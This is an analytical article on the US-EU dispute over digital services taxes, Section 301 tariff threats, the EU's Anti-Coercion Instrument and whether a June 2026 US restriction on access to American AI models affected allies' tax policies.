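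The US Trade Representative (USTR), the president's chief trade negotiator, can open a case on its own or after a company petitions for one. The USTR must ask the foreign government for consultations. It then collects written comments, holds hearings and decides whether the practice meets the test. If it proposes tariffs, it must also invite comments on them.

In December 2019 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) found that France's digital tax discriminated against American companies and proposed duties of up to 100 per cent on $2.4 billion of French goods, including sparkling wine. France and the United States agreed on a truce the next month. In June 2020 Washington opened ten more cases, against Britain, Italy, Spain, the EU and six others. With the French case, the investigations covered 11 jurisdictions, according to USTR's *Section 301 Investigations*.

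A year later the Biden administration announced 25 per cent tariffs on goods from six of these countries and immediately suspended them. In October 2021 Austria, Britain, France, Italy and Spain promised to drop their taxes when a global agreement took effect, and the United States dropped the tariffs. But the agreement never took effect, and Trump withdrew American support for it on his first day back in office in January 2025. The taxes therefore remained, and the United States still objected to them. The tariff Trump threatened on French wine in June 2026 was nearly the same as the one his first administration had proposed more than six years earlier.

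### Canada drops its tax and Britain keeps one

Canada had its own 3 per cent tax, and the first payments, covering revenue back to 2022, were due on 30 June 2025. Trump broke off trade talks over it on 27 June, and two days later the Canadian government announced that it would drop the tax.

The talks resumed, but Canada gained little from the concession. On 1 August Trump raised the tariff on many Canadian goods from 25 to 35 per cent, and in October he broke off talks again, this time over a television advertisement. He might have been harsher if Canada had kept the tax, but governments elsewhere could see that dropping it had not protected Canada from further tariffs.

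Britain kept its digital services tax. When it announced a trade deal with the United States on 8 May 2025, Downing Street said the tax was unchanged. The next day, according to TaxWatch, the prime minister would not promise to leave it unchanged and mentioned "ongoing discussions". RPC's lawyers saw an argument against trading the tax away, because other countries and companies might conclude that they could bargain over Britain's tax policy.

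In the summer of 2025, the EU agreed to a deal that capped American tariffs on most of its exports at 15 per cent. The deal did not cover digital taxes (ABC News, *Trump threatens 100% tax on European imports*, 2026), so each side could think it had kept its position on them.

Within weeks, Trump also threatened the EU over its competition policy. On 5 September 2025, he said he might open a Section 301 case after the Commission fined Google $3.5 billion for breaking competition law (Fortnam, 2025, *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*). In December, USTR threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies if the EU did not change its taxes and rules.

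### How the threat grew in 2026

In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed on almost every country under emergency powers. Hours later he imposed a new 10 per cent tariff under another part of the 1974 Act, but that part allows tariffs for only 150 days, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). The administration needed a lasting replacement by late July. Section 301 tariffs can last longer, and in March USTR used that section to open cases against 16 trading partners, including the EU, over surplus factory output.

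The ruling was probably the main reason the digital tax dispute revived. US officials were looking for foreign practices that could justify tariffs under Section 301, and they already had years of findings on digital taxes.

The EU gave its final approval to the trade deal on 25 June, according to *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (Stan, 2026). ABC News dates the approval to May, probably because it counts from an earlier stage of the EU's procedure. On 26 June Trump wrote that any country that imposed a digital tax on American companies would face a 100 per cent tariff on all its goods. The tariff would start at once and override any trade deal, signed or not. He mentioned European countries that were "close to actually doing this", so the threat seemed to be mainly about new taxes. He did not make clear whether it also covered France, Italy, Spain and Britain, which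 already had digital taxes.

The threatened tariffs put far more money at risk than the taxes raised. The British tax raises a little over £800 million a year, while Britain sells roughly £60 billion of goods a year to the United States, about 75 times as much. Britain would not lose the full value of each lost sale, because firms would save the cost of making the goods and could sell some of them elsewhere. But even if Britain lost only £1 of income for every £10 of lost sales, a 13 per cent fall in exports to the United States would cancel out the revenue from the tax. A tariff that doubled the price of goods at the border would probably cut exports by much more than that. It would also hurt makers of cars, medicines and whisky, who have nothing to do with the tax and would press the government to drop it.

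But the size of the threat also makes it less believable. American buyers would pay much of the tariff, and it was unclear which law would let Trump impose it immediately. Section 301 would have been too slow, since USTR took more than eight months to reach its findings on surplus factory output and even then had only proposed tariffs.

The Commission's spokesman, Olof Gill, called such measures "unjustified" and promised the EU would respond "swiftly and decisively". He defended the taxes, saying they applied to all large companies, wherever they came from.

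### The Google fine and the position in December

On 23 July the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that stops the largest online platforms from favouring their own services. American officials treat such fines and digital taxes as parts of one policy, although the fine is a penalty for breaking a competition rule. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer complained the same day that the EU's fines on Google alone came to over 2 per cent of the EU's budget. In USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026), he wrote that dialogue "can only take place during a ceasefire".

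The next day Trump announced a Section 301 investigation of the EU. He predicted that the penalties would be "entirely reversed" and that a substantial tariff would follow (Superville and Binkley, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). The White House had just announced tariffs on more than 60 countries, including the EU, for failing to keep out goods made with forced labour. These replaced the temporary 10 per cent tariff. Trump has carried out some of his tariff threats and backed away from others (South China Morning Post, *Trump vows fresh tariffs on EU*, 2026).

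At the start of December, Washington was preparing tariffs against the EU with a different justification. On 25 November Greer found that 14 economies, including the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, had unfairly built up surplus factory capacity. He proposed a 15 per cent tariff on EU goods, with comments due by 5 January 2027 and hearings on 25 January, according to Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026).

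Sources disagree on how much this would add to the price of European goods. Financial News describes the 15 per cent as net of ordinary duties and existing Section 301 tariffs. A product already subject to a 3 per cent duty and a 10 per cent forced-labour tariff would therefore face a further 2 per cent, keeping the total at the 15 per cent the trade deal allows. *USA hotar EU-handeln igen* (Nilsson 2026), a Swedish newsletter article, instead reports that tariffs on the affected industries would rise from 15 to 20 per cent, which would breach the deal. The Commission asked Washington to keep to the 15 per cent cap, according to HuffPost Greece.

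In December, Nilsson still gave 15 per cent as the current rate for these industries, so Trump had apparently not applied his 100 per cent tariff to the EU, although France, Italy and Spain had digital taxes when he threatened it. Britain also had one, but it was not even among the 16 economies investigated over factory capacity.

The European Parliament may make the EU's next move. The Commission has to report to it by the end of 2026 on how the trade deal is working, and Parliament could vote to end the EU's zero tariff on American goods. According to Nilsson, the United States has removed the 50 per cent tariff from only about three quarters of the European steel and aluminium goods it had promised to relieve. The Irish trade minister, Helen McEntee, took these removals as proof that dialogue works.

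### Why the EU has not used its Anti-Coercion Instrument

The Anti-Coercion Instrument, the EU's 2023 law against trade pressure, covers threats as well as restrictions. Trump's threat of 26 June fits the law closely because he named both the policy and the punishment.

The Commission first examines the case, normally for up to four months. National governments then decide whether it amounts to coercion, which requires the agreement of at least 15 of the 27, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. The EU must try to negotiate before it retaliates. If negotiation fails, the Commission can propose tariffs, limits on foreign companies' access to public contracts, or restrictions on services, investment and intellectual property. Restrictions on services matter most here, since the United States sells the EU far more digital services than it buys.

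The EU has threatened to use the instrument against the United States but has not done so. A trade war would hurt some members more than others. Ireland hosts the European headquarters of several American technology firms and sells large quantities of medicines to the United States, and Germany sells cars there. Most members also depend on American weapons and intelligence. The procedure takes months, and Trump has often dropped a threat within weeks, so a government that expects him to back down has little reason to start it.

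Trade ministers were just as cautious on 30 November 2026. The Dutch minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, asked for support against an American bill that would restrict sales by the chip-machine maker ASML. Nilsson reports that his colleagues backed him in principle but told him it was too early to discuss how the EU should respond if Washington went ahead.

Trump made several threats between September 2025 and July 2026, and he may have concluded that the EU would not use the instrument. That weakens the case some officials would make, that the instrument is meant to deter and is working well if nobody has to use it.

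### Whether the taxes discriminate

The American complaint is that these policies single out American companies. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, has made the fullest case, though mainly about the Digital Markets Act. In its report, Broadbent and colleagues point out that five of the seven companies the EU has designated under that law are American, and the other two are China's ByteDance and the Dutch travel site Booking.com. They also argue that European technology firms have long operated freely in the United States, and that the EU's approach is spreading to countries such as Brazil and South Korea.

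The report recommends using a Section 301 case to apply pressure and negotiate, not to start a trade war. ITIF (2026) supported Trump's investigation when he announced it in July.

Digital taxes are open to the same complaint. Neither the British nor the French tax mentions nationality, but high thresholds exclude most local firms, and American companies lead in the taxed activities. TaxWatch disputes that the British tax overwhelmingly targets American firms and counts around fifty groups that pay it. But *Digital services tax* (2025), a briefing by a British campaign group, reports that five groups paid 90 per cent of the receipts in the first year. Both can be right, since a few of the many payers provide most of the revenue. HMRC does not publish the payers' names, but the largest are almost certainly American.

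Tax officials would reply that a tax on the largest search engines will fall mostly on Americans because Americans own them. American customs duties on cars likewise fall mostly on foreigners without being aimed at any one of them. This is a good defence of the principle, but a weaker defence of the particular lists of taxed services. If governments wanted only to tax value created by users, they could include other services that also use users' data. Politicians in several countries have also sold these taxes to voters as a way to make the American giants pay.

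Europeans object to the tariffs Trump threatened in response to their digital taxes. Aslak Berg's *Trump targets EU digital taxes with 100% tariff threat* (Centre for European Reform, 2026) calls Trump's measures "a dramatic attempt to intervene in other countries' internal regulation and taxation". It argues that they would make access to the American market depend on following American preferences, a precedent the EU could not accept.

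Trade agreements often limit what countries may tax, so American objections to a foreign tax are not in themselves improper. Berg's point is stronger against the way Trump pressed those objections. The United States would decide alone whether a tax was unfair, then punish exporters of unrelated goods, in breach of a deal it had just made. The EU could hardly rely on a promised 15 per cent tariff cap if any new national tax could raise the rate to 100 per cent. Someone who accepts ITIF's view of the taxes can still object to this.

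### Whether the loss of AI access played a part

The disputes over digital taxes and access to American AI models both intensified in June 2026, but losing access does not appear to have led allies to tax or retaliate. After 12 June, the governments that objected most to the order asked for access or promised money for their own AI instead of introducing or raising taxes in response. The tariff threats in those weeks came from Washington.

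The European actions that angered Trump also began too early to be replies to the order. France's tax dates from 2019, and the Commission opened its first investigations of Google under the Digital Markets Act in March 2024, more than two years before the fine. The American complaints predate the order too. Broadbent and colleagues published their case for retaliation on 10 June, two days before the order.

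The two disputes had separate timetables that happened to overlap. Anthropic released Fable 5 in the weeks before Trump's 4 July deadline for the EU to start carrying out its trade deal, and the temporary tariff expired later in July.

Washington's actions in June are hard to explain as an attempt to use the models as leverage in the tax dispute. The order shut out France, but also Canada, which had dropped its tax a year earlier, and Germany and Japan, which had no such tax. When Lutnick lifted the order on 30 June, four days after Trump's threat, French and British users got Fable 5 back along with everyone else. If the administration had wanted to trade access for tax repeal, it would have kept them waiting.

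The officials' statements from that summer also do not tie a tax, a fine or a countermeasure to model access. In his 23 July statement, Greer complained about fines, Google's Android and search services, and a state-backed loan to Airbus, but did not mention AI models. Trump threatened tariffs on goods in his 26 June post. Gill defended the taxes without mentioning the lost access to models.

Officials had linked digital taxes to other kinds of technology before the order. In August 2025, ten months before Lutnick restricted a model, Trump threatened more tariffs and export restrictions on American technology and chips against countries that kept digital taxes or rules. This was the closest he came to linking the two disputes. In December 2025 the United States paused a technology agreement with Britain that covered joint work on AI. The press reported that American complaints included British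 digital rules and food standards.

Trade deals have also included AI hardware. In an August 2025 joint statement with the United States, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt security rules like the American ones. The United States promised to try to make those exports easier. A future deal could offer access to AI models on similar terms, though the 2025 statement did not.

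A tax would also be a poor response to the loss of a model. The British and French taxes fall mainly on search, advertising and marketplaces, so raising them would hit Google, Meta and Amazon but barely affect Anthropic. A new tax takes a year or more to pass, while the June outage lasted 18 days. Restrictions on American services under the Anti-Coercion Instrument could be better targeted, but they might deprive Europeans of the models that the Commission was asking Washington to restore. The Commission's milder tone at the G7 suggests that the need for access may well have made European governments more careful.

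Allies' efforts to build their own AI, such as the Commission's plan to favour European firms in sensitive public contracts, could affect trade more than any tax. Broadbent and colleagues already list "sovereignty requirements" among the EU practices that a Section 301 case should address. In December 2025, USTR threatened European service companies and named Mistral among those that had enjoyed free access to the American market, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. If European governments respond to the June order by buying from Mistral, Washington could treat those purchases as discrimination and impose tariffs.
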